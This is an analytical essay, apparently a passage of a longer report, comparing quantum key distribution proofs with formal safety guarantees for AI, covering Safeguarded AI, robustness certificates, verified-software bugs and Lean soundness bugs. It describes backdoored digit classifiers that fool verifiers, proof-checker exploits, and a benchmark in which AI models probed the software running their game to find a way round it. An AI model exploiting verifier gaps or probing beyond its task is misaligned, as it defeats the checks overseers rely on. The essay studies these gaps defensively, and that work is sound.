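Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. A neural network would learn a task, and other AI tools would convert what it had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark's talk included a small demonstration in which his group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The experiment shows that the conversion is possible, but addition has a short, exact specification, unlike most tasks people give to large AI models.

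They support the proposal with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable attacker may find. This is a good reason to look for proofs, but the argument is about a mathematical description of the computer and does not show that the physical machine matches it. Even if a proof exists, it might be too long for anyone to find.

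The physical claim still depends on problems that Tegmark and Omohundro list as unsolved. Engineers would need a formal theory of secure hardware that limits the error from treating a physical device as a computation. They would also need trustworthy sensors and, ideally, proof that a device detects every physically possible form of tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which somebody hides a tiny component in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges that component until it gives the attacker access. The chip's logical design would look correct, so a proof about that design would not reveal the attack.

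The 2023 paper also predicted that AI would soon transform the search for proofs, and that prediction has held up well. Better proof search does not address the hardware problems, though, because it does not show that a sensor or chip behaves as modeled.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the largest public test of these ideas described here, has already changed direction. The £59 million programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who led the paper on guaranteed safe AI, and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would allow an action only if verification showed it was safe.

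In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

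Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and he is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to verify software and hardware, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so they have had little time to produce results.

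The programme still funds theory for modelling physical and uncertain systems, but its main applications are now proofs about software and hardware, not about an advanced AI system's effects on the world. This makes success more likely, because the specifications are easier to write and testers can attack the finished products. It also means the programme may succeed without showing that guaranteed safe AI works for general-purpose systems. Ammann notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

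### The assumptions side by side

The table pairs the main assumptions behind each guarantee with the closest assumption in QKD.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Closest assumption in QKD |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | The network on real hardware gives the same results as the mathematical one | The source and detectors behave as the proof describes |
| Certified robustness | An attacker changes the input by no more than the certified distance | Eve can send in no more light than a stated limit, as in the bounds on reflected light |
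| Randomized smoothing | The noise is random in the stated way, and an attacker cannot predict it | Eve cannot predict the choices of bits and bases |
| Software proof | The hardware and any unverified code work as modelled | Alice's and Bob's ordinary computers carry out the protocol as written |
| Software proof | Attackers use only the routes that the proof considers | Nothing leaves the laboratories except the intended signals and messages, and Eve has no way in |
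| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model includes every effect that matters for safety | The description of the devices includes every property that matters for secrecy |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The specification rules out everything that people would regard as unacceptable harm | The definition of secrecy covers every way in which Alice and Bob might use the key |
| Physically impossible harm | The hardware follows its formal model even under physical attack | Components keep their measured properties when Eve shines light into them |
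| Physically impossible harm | The physical theory used in the proof is correct | Quantum theory describes the devices and Eve's actions correctly and completely |

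## Have guarantees about AI and verified software failed in the same way?

They largely have. Researchers have found false robustness certificates, as well as bugs in software with machine-checked proofs. In most cases the mathematics was right, but it did not describe the running system or the property that users cared about.

Bernstein's division of a theorem into L, P and S helps sort these cases. In a failure of world, the system's surroundings, such as a network or an attacker, do something the proof rules out. In a failure of system description, the system differs from its description, as the blinded detectors did. In a failure of property, the guarantee is true but covers something other than what users need, as with the early definition of a secret key. A few cases fit none of these because the proof checker made a mistake or never ran.

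| Case | What went wrong | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness certificates | The proof was about exact numbers, but real computers round | System description |
| Certificates for altered pictures | The certificate did not cover whether the label was right | Property |
| Wi-Fi encryption | The proof covered the key's secrecy but not how often a device installed it | Property |
| A distributed data store | The network lost and duplicated messages | World |
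| Code around verified programs | Unverified parts did not behave as the proof assumed | System description |
| A cryptographic library | The specification contained a wrong number | Property |
| The same library | A false statement passed because the build settings skipped its proof | The check itself |
| The proof checker Lean | It accepted proofs of false statements | The check itself |

### Why the order of a sum matters

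Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits. The double-precision format holds about 16 decimal digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it has no odd numbers. If a computer adds 1 to 2⁵³, it has to round the result and normally gets 2⁵³ again. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1.

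Each neuron in a network may add up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. When the additions run in parallel, the order can vary at random between runs. The resulting differences in the sum are usually tiny, but a guarantee about the deployed network has to cover them.

Careful verifiers round their own calculations outwards, so their range always contains the ideal network's output. This makes them theoretically sound, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that it does not make them practically sound, because the deployed network's output can still fall outside the range.

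For example, suppose a verifier adds the same three numbers as (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. It never has to round, so its range runs from 1 to 1. A deployed network that calculates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ instead gets 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had used the network's order, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 both down and up, and its range would have been 0 to 2, which includes both answers.

Szász and colleagues proved that bound propagation is safe if it performs operations in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed network. If the network might use any order, a verifier may use one that misses a possible output. Adding the largest numbers first does not solve this, and they suspect that no efficient method can find a safe order in general.

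### Networks that changed their behaviour

To test whether verifiers would notice this gap, Szász and colleagues made five versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, each with hidden behaviour that depended on the computing environment rather than the picture. Each version labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly under normal conditions, but only 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active.

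Two versions reacted to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of the additions. The researchers ran those three in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two processor types and two batch sizes.

They then tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations. Some possible environment would change every label, so a verifier passed only if it certified none of the 100 test pictures.

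| What triggered the hidden behaviour | Where it appeared | Configurations misled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At whichever precision the researchers had chosen | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is the most worrying in practice, because a company could easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and deploy it in 32-bit. The hardest order network misled every verifier but never misbehaved in any environment tried, so it shows a gap in the guarantee but is not a working attack. Four configurations passed the harder order test, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because those methods aren't guaranteed to cover every order.

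These failures came from describing the system inaccurately. The verifiers were right about the ideal network, which is not the one the buyer runs. As with detector blinding, the usual checks would not reveal the problem, because a buyer who tested the network in the wrong environment would see normal accuracy. But the attack requires someone to tamper with the network before the buyer receives it, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks get false certificates.

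The 2025 paper does not offer a fix. It suggests that to be sound in practice, a verifier would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, ideally a fixed order of operations that the verifier copies exactly. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

Murray looked at whether ordinary networks have this problem too, testing a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses the Lipschitz check. The certifier has a formal proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic contains no rounding errors. The check also overestimates how sensitive a network is, and this overestimate might have been large enough to offset the network's rounding errors.

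It was not. Murray ran three searches for pairs of pictures that lay within the certified distance of each other but got different labels.

The first search looked for any such pair, however close together, and stopped after finding 30 for each of three image classifiers. The certified distances were at most about 0.000002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than one step on the usual brightness scale. These pairs disprove the guarantee but would hardly matter to a user.

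The second search used ordinary test pictures and the distances at which researchers normally evaluate these classifiers. It found no false certificates.

In the third search, the attacker could alter the network's weights. Murray made changes that almost cancel out in exact arithmetic but increase rounding errors about a millionfold. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures at the normal distance. The search found 24 false certificates among those. For the other two classifiers, it found 204 and 370, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued. The true numbers may be higher, because the search could miss some.

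The certifier does not account for rounding errors, so it cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals. Its certificates for the original networks held at normal distances only because their rounding errors happened to be small.

### What the repaired theorem adds

The original check requires the score gap m to exceed L × r, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Murray's repaired theorem requires

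m > L × r + E₁ + E₂,

where m is now the gap between the scores that the computer actually produced. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the given picture, and E₂ limits it for every other picture within distance r.

The check needs both terms because L describes only the exact network. The proof first converts the computed gap into an exact one, which can reduce it by up to E₁. It then moves to another picture, where the exact gap may be smaller by up to L × r. Finally, it converts the exact gap back to a computed one, which can reduce it by up to E₂.

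In the small network from the earlier example, m was 0.6 and L was about 3.70. At a distance of 0.16, L × r is 0.592, which is 0.008 less than m. The check issues a certificate if E₁ and E₂ are 0.001 each, but not if they are 0.005 each.

The theorem also requires a check at each layer that no number becomes too large for the format, because the limits on rounding do not apply if one does. Its error bounds hold for any order of addition within a sum, but the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order.

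The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the three searches and certified nothing at normal distances for the altered networks. Its stricter checks only slightly reduced the share of test pictures with a certificate for the original digit classifier, from 95.74% to 95.50%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised it to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many large AI models use, the method certified nothing.

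The repair also assumes, among other things, that calculations follow standard rounding rules. The popular library TensorFlow breaks these by replacing some extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software and tested that it followed the rules. Nobody had tested the corresponding assumption in the proof behind the Clavis2 patch. Still, Murray's theorem does not cover some specialised hardware, and the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

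### The code around the proof

Verified software has had similar trouble at the boundary between what was proved and what was not. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of work.

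| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server lost data if it crashed while saving |
| Specifications | 2 | A system could run a request twice and still pass |
| Tools that ran the proofs | 3 | A crash in the tools counted as a successful proof |

Two of the 11 bugs in the connecting code were failures of world. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message exactly once, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A lost message could stop users from ever seeing an update, and a duplicate could overwrite new data with old. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network meets the stated conditions. They were right, but users whose network didn't meet those conditions could still end up with wrong data.

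The other nine were failures of system description. Verdi's connecting code, for example, was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when it received only part of one. Another crash happened inside code generated from Verdi's proved program, when a server that had to list more than 500,000 missed requests ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not model.

A more recent dispute concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the part of the messaging app Signal that protects conversations against quantum computers. In a security advisory, Cryspen (2026) confirmed fixing several problems and credited Kobeissi with reporting some of them.

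Even for the verified code in libcrux, the proofs are about a translation of the code. Programmers write the code in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F*, a language in which they can prove things about it. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, identifies three kinds of gap between the two versions, including translation steps that distort the original code.

The proof checker Lean had a gap that closely resembles the rounding problem. Lean defines each function mathematically but can also run a compiled version for speed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an extreme input for which the two versions of one text function gave different answers. Accepting both answers produced a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. As a joke, the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few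 lines.

The trick worked only if the user let Lean treat the compiled program's answer as evidence. Lean lists that choice among a proof's assumptions, where a careful reader would have spotted it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

### Guarantees for the wrong property

A guarantee can also be true of the deployed system and still not help its users. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but smooth changes to pictures, mostly by making areas lighter or darker. The pictures still looked natural to people, but the classifier gave them wrong labels along with certificates, such as labelling a black swan as a hook.

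The changes were larger than the certified distance, so the original picture lay outside the region the certificate covered. Every picture inside that region did get the same label, but the label was wrong. Ghiasi and colleagues stressed that the certificates were still technically correct.

The size of a certificate did not reveal that a picture had been altered either. On a standard set of small photographs, classifiers protected by randomized smoothing gave altered pictures larger certified distances, on average, than natural ones at all four noise levels tested. At one level, the average was 0.65 for altered pictures and 0.47 for natural ones. On a set of larger photographs, the average was larger for altered pictures only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly.

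The attack also worked against bound propagation. At the larger of the two distances tested, about 33% of altered pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, while only 28–29% of natural pictures received one for the correct label.

This is a failure of property, because users want to know that a label is right or that nobody has tampered with the picture, and the certificate covers neither. *Et Tu Certifications (2023)* later warned that certificates can give users a false sense of security, because an altered picture can also have one. It also found that certificates can help an attacker who wants to change a picture as little as possible. A certificate shows that no change below a certain size will work, so the attacker can skip those. The paper's new attack found smaller changes than comparable attacks 74% more often.

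Later work on larger models and Murray's repair for rounding did not change what a certificate covers.

The best-known software example is the 2017 attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved that its handshake, in which a device and a network agree on a key, keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some traffic.

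The attacker never learned the key, so the proofs remained true, but they did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. König and colleagues found a similar fault in the early definition of a secret QKD key, which also did not cover how the key would be used.

IronFleet's specification had a similar omission. Users generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once. IronFleet's code did so, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

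A specification can also be plainly wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes an error in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of agreeing on keys. (The post calls Cryspen "CE Labs", and Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software.) One step divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number, which requires adding half the divisor first. The specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for a different step that divides by 3,329. For an input of 0 and a divisor of 2, it gives 1,664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

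The library's code used the right number, so this error did not affect users. But complete verification against that specification would have failed for the correct code and succeeded for code with the same mistake. In another post, Symbolic Software (2026) reports an error in the specification of certain processor instructions, which made the proofs that relied on it unsound.

### When the check itself fails

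Computer checking can settle whether a proof is correct only if the check runs and the checker works. IronFleet's build tool reported that a program had passed if the proof software crashed, and IronFleet came with incompatible files that made that software crash. A developer could therefore have "verified" any program, including an incorrect one.

In libcrux, one proof relied on a statement that certain numbers are always 0 or 1, but they can be as large as 4,095. According to Symbolic Software, the false statement remained because the default settings skip slow proofs and no automated process re-enabled them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed that part of the library as fully verified.

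In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code and that the company reruns its proofs with every change. Symbolic Software answered the same day. The two companies were already in an open dispute, but Symbolic Software's criticism quotes specific lines of public code and settings that anyone can inspect. Cryspen may be right about the code, since the errors were in the specification and the proofs, and Symbolic Software itself found the corresponding ML-KEM code correct. Cryspen's claim that it reruns its proofs with every change is harder to defend.

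Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, also had a fault. In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and Lean accepted it. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the proof exploited a kernel error that made any statement provable, including 0 = 1. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed nothing unusual, and a separately written checker also accepted the proof.

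Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day another researcher identified the error. Nobody was likely to trigger the error by accident, because the false proof had to be carefully constructed and to run its own code inside Lean.

The risk is greater if a proof's author might cheat, as a powerful AI system might under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for proof-carrying code. De Moura expects more such cases and has warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". A small checker is still much easier to examine than a large AI model, but it must withstand deliberate attacks as well as catch honest mistakes.

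### Where verification worked

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none. These are errors in how a system carries out its protocol, the complicated rules by which servers agree. They also examined 555 bug reports from a single year for four widely used unverified systems, and 12 were about protocols. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, but each had at least one protocol bug that year.

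Fonseca and colleagues attribute this success to redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a bug in ordinary code, but a bug in verified code also requires a mistake in the specification or the tools that hides the first.

The best-known evidence comes from compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these bugs were in CompCert, which has a formal proof covering most of its work. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, CompCert's bugs were all in the unverified part that first reads the code, not in the verified optimisation stages, which rewrite programs to run faster.

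The same article reports a more recent test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. In April 2026, the author removed the proofs and documentation to hide any sign that the code was verified, and gave the rest to an AI agent to attack. The agent ran the program about 106 million times with unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, although such errors have caused security holes in similar programs for decades.

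It did find a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program, which is a failure of system description. It also found that a small, specially made file could crash lean-zip's code for opening archives, which had no specification or proofs.

The test was good at detecting crashes and memory errors but less good at detecting incorrect output. Confidence that the output is right depends on the proofs. One of the main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that left files uncompressed could satisfy that theorem too.

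Bhargavan reports on HACL*, an older cryptographic library that he helped build and that is part of Firefox and Linux. It contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified programs and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but most bugs were in the connecting code. This is his account of his own project, but it agrees with what the outside testers found in CompCert, lean-zip and the distributed systems.

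## How far does the comparison between quantum cryptography and AI carry?

The argument from QKD to AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A proof covers only systems and surroundings that match its description.
2. Working QKD equipment repeatedly differed from its description in ways that an attacker could use.
3. Guarantees about AI also depend on descriptions of a system, its surroundings and the property that people want.
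4. Those descriptions are no more reliable than the ones in QKD.
5. Therefore, the chance that a description is wrong makes up most of the risk that remains after a proof.

Premise 1 is a point of logic, and nobody in this debate disputes it. For premise 2, there is strong evidence that such differences exist but only weak evidence of how common they are. Researchers chose which equipment to attack, usually had it in their own laboratories, and in most cases measured a weakness without stealing a key. They found about one new attack a year, which shows that designers kept missing weaknesses but doesn't measure how often products fail.

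Premise 3 is also true, though the descriptions vary greatly in size. A proof that an AI agent can write to only one folder has to describe some access-control code and the machine that runs it, while a proof that a household robot never injures anyone has to describe homes and the people in them. Only premise 4 is doubtful, because it holds for some AI guarantees and not for others.

### Adding up the risk

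Let ε be the highest probability of failure that a theorem allows when its assumptions hold, and let δ (delta) be the probability that they do not hold. If the worst happens whenever an assumption is false, then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in ten billion and δ at 5%, the bound is 5.00000001%. A better theorem could remove only the last digit, while halving δ would halve the whole bound. (The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured δ for a QKD product or an AI system.)

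Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general formula for estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe X at one in a billion is really giving the chance if its own argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. Even a perfect proof for one of Tegmark and Omohundro's machines would only set P(X | A) to zero, without changing the term for catastrophe when the argument is flawed.

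The simpler bound, ε + δ, is calculated as if a false assumption always caused a failure. This is too pessimistic for accidents. If δ is 5% and a false assumption leads to harm one time in a thousand, the risk from false assumptions is one in 20,000. But an attacker who finds the false assumption can raise that risk towards 5%.

### When somebody searches for the gap

Engineers often estimate a failure rate by counting failures in normal use. For detector blinding, that count would have been zero, because no honest user sends blinding light. A buyer would therefore have learned almost nothing about δ from years of normal operation.

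Suppose a system's description is wrong for one input in a million. Someone who encounters inputs at random will see an error about once in a million uses. An attacker who buys a copy and privately tries ten million random inputs has about a 99.995% chance of finding at least one error, and can then exploit it every time.

Against an attacker, δ is therefore the chance that the system has a gap the attacker can find. It depends on the attacker's skill, access and time, so it can rise even if the system doesn't change.

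Identical products, including copies of one AI model, also share their flaws. If 1,000 units each had an independent 5% chance of a flaw, about 50 would be vulnerable. If they all have the same design, there is a 95% chance that none is vulnerable and a 5% chance that all are.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. Combining QKD with post-quantum cryptography works this way. If each had a 5% chance of a hidden flaw and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%.

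### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, supports formal verification as one method among several, but he argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of its advocates claim too much. Guaranteed safe AI requires a world model, and someone then has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He thinks this moves the problem without solving it. He would rather list the dangers directly and ask why each one would or would not happen.

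The history of QKD only partly supports him. The repair to Clavis2 only moved the problem to a new assumption about detectors, which turned out to be false. Decoy states also moved the problem, but to Alice's own laser, which she can measure.

Replacing one assumption with another helps if the new one is easier to check. In a warehouse, "nobody here moves faster than 2 metres per second" is easier to check than "this neural network always steers safely". Nobody has yet shown that a model of a whole society would be easier to check than the AI system acting in it.

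Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Robustness certificates are a weak rebuttal because they cover such a narrow property. A better one is a verified controller that can override the network, as in the warehouse, though this works only where someone can specify which actions are safe.

He doubts that anyone can do this for the DNA synthesisers that Tegmark and Omohundro want to build, which would refuse to make dangerous sequences. He says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

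In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued more broadly against such proposals, saying that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He said that, at best, there might be guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. One reason he gave was that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a verifier to use.

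### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of bridges. There are about five million in the world, and many have stood for centuries. Their designers rely on equations, tables of material properties and rules about where each applies. Engineers could write these in a formal language such as Lean and supply a proof with every new design that it follows the rules. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

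Other participants in the discussion objected that these rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand, and that a malicious designer could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and this is his main reason for wanting proofs. A proof can cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries, while tests cover only some of them. He believes that only proof can give assurance against very capable adversaries.

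He is right about testing, and QKD needs proofs for the same reason. But a proof's guarantee depends heavily on what the "specified class" includes. BB84's proofs set no limit on Eve's computing power but still left out detector blinding. An adversary who can get past every test is also more likely to find whatever a proof's description omits. More capable adversaries therefore make proofs more valuable but also increase δ.

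Omohundro replied to the point about missing rules that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that matters on Earth, apart from extreme energies and gravity. The critics answered that nobody can use this theory to calculate how water freezes, let alone how a brain-sized network behaves. Engineers use a different approximation for each task, and each approximation leaves something out.

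Omohundro responded that a proof does not have to simulate a system. We can use conservation of energy to work out the farthest a weight on a spring can ever travel without calculating its path. This is a good answer where such a law exists, but nobody knows of one for the decisions of a large neural network. Omohundro accepts that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict, which is why he wants machines to require a proof with every request from an AI system.

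In 2024, a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A critic in the discussion asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. In a circuit diagram, power sources never fail, and the answer would be impossible to calculate from basic physics.

Omohundro replied that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but they can bound how likely failures are, limit the damage and make failures harder for an attacker to trigger. This goal is more modest than making harm impossible, and much easier to defend. It also puts his position closer to Dickson's, because a bound on how often generators fail has to come from data about real generators.

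In the same discussion, he said he aimed to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, which does not require proving that a general-purpose AI system behaves well. ARIA's programme has since moved toward that aim.

### Where AI is easier, and where it is harder

Digital systems can match their descriptions much more closely than optical hardware can. No two photodiodes are identical, but two computers can perform the same operations in the same order and get the same bits. Szász and colleagues proved that bound propagation is safe under those conditions, and no equivalent proof exists for a detector.

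Software is also easier to repair than hardware. Lean's kernel error had a fix the same day, whereas Clavis2's hardware could not run the full countermeasure. But a patch cannot undo harm already done, and a developer cannot patch copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

Premise 4 is therefore probably false for narrow guarantees about code. The descriptions these guarantees rely on can be more reliable than those in QKD, which fits the good record of verified compilers and cryptographic libraries.

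Guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world are harder to make, partly because harm is harder to define than secrecy. There is no definition of harm comparable to the one theorists use for secrecy, which states exactly how far a key is from an ideal one. Even for secrecy, their early definition accepted unsafe keys.

One of Omohundro's critics gave the example of an ordinary program that has no faults of its own but could still send a series of normal-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, a proof would have to describe every computer the program could reach.

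AI also lacks an accepted theory of how learned models behave. Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). The probability that the argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

In QKD, P(T) is very close to 1, because quantum theory limits what Eve can do with a photon, whatever equipment she invents. No theory sets similar limits on what a language model will do in a new situation. Robustness certificates avoid this problem by treating the network as arithmetic, but they can then guarantee only properties of that arithmetic.

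Finally, an AI system that is trying to complete a task could itself look for a way around its restrictions without anyone having planned it, whereas a badly made detector does not look for ways to mislead Bob.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) asked five AI models to break cryptographic schemes by winning a formally defined game. It kept the secrets in a separate container so that the models would have to attack the cryptography itself. When they judged a full-strength scheme to be secure, most models spent their remaining time probing the software that ran the game. One model ran hundreds of scripted sessions for each probe.

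The benchmark's design did not allow any such bypass, and the models had instructions to win, so this is not evidence of hidden aims. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, tried a real attack and then conceded. But the result shows that capable systems will test the boundary between a formal game and the machine that runs it, where most QKD failures occurred.

For broad guarantees, premise 4 is therefore too generous to AI. Their descriptions are likely to be less reliable than those in QKD.

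### AI that writes proofs

Dickson doubted that AI would do much for formal verification until it was too late. Omohundro reported expert forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026. Omohundro was much closer on this point. AI systems now settle major open problems. For example, they have disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that many of the recent results come with a machine-checkable proof or an easily verified counterexample.

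Mathematicians had agreed on what these problems meant long before anyone solved them, but safety properties have no agreed statement. Green warns that machine-checked proofs remain "highly sensitive" to the theorem's formulation, which often takes human experts to check.

The formula from Ord and colleagues can be used to estimate how far better proofs alone would reduce the risk of error. Suppose the theory is adequate with a probability of 99.99%, the model with 95% and the calculations with 99%. The chance that something is wrong is then about 6.0%. Perfect proof checking would raise the figure for the calculations to 100% and reduce the chance of error to about 5.0%. After that, making proofs easier to produce would not reduce it further unless the model also improved.

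However, making proofs easier to produce can also make it easier to improve the formal description of a device. Theorists often simplify a description because an accurate one is too hard to work with, and AI may remove the need for some of those simplifications. Engineers could also redo a proof whenever a test showed that a component behaved differently from its description. AI can help write the description too, but somebody still has to compare it with the device.

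Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above a certain Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action instead.

The theorem is too narrow to support this conclusion. It shows that a verifier cannot prove that a highly complex piece of behaviour is both safe and highly complex, which leaves open whether it can prove safety alone. For example, if the rule were that every record must begin with a 0, a verifier could check any record, however complex the rest was. Hasan's recommendation may still be sensible.

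### AI that finds flaws

HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

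HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not shown whether finding one efficiently was possible. The model found such a symmetry, and for the smallest version, HAWK-256, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

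The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack. *Beyond LWE* (2026) puts the work needed to break HAWK-512 at 2¹⁰⁸, down from 2¹⁵⁰. HAWK was not in use anywhere. Doubling its key size would have restored its strength, but small keys were one of its main attractions. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

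The scheme was just as weak during those two years of review as afterwards. Reviewers had good reasons for their confidence, but a new kind of search overturned it within days. Green notes that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. A long period without a successful attack is therefore weaker evidence of security than it used to be, especially if all the earlier searches relied on people.

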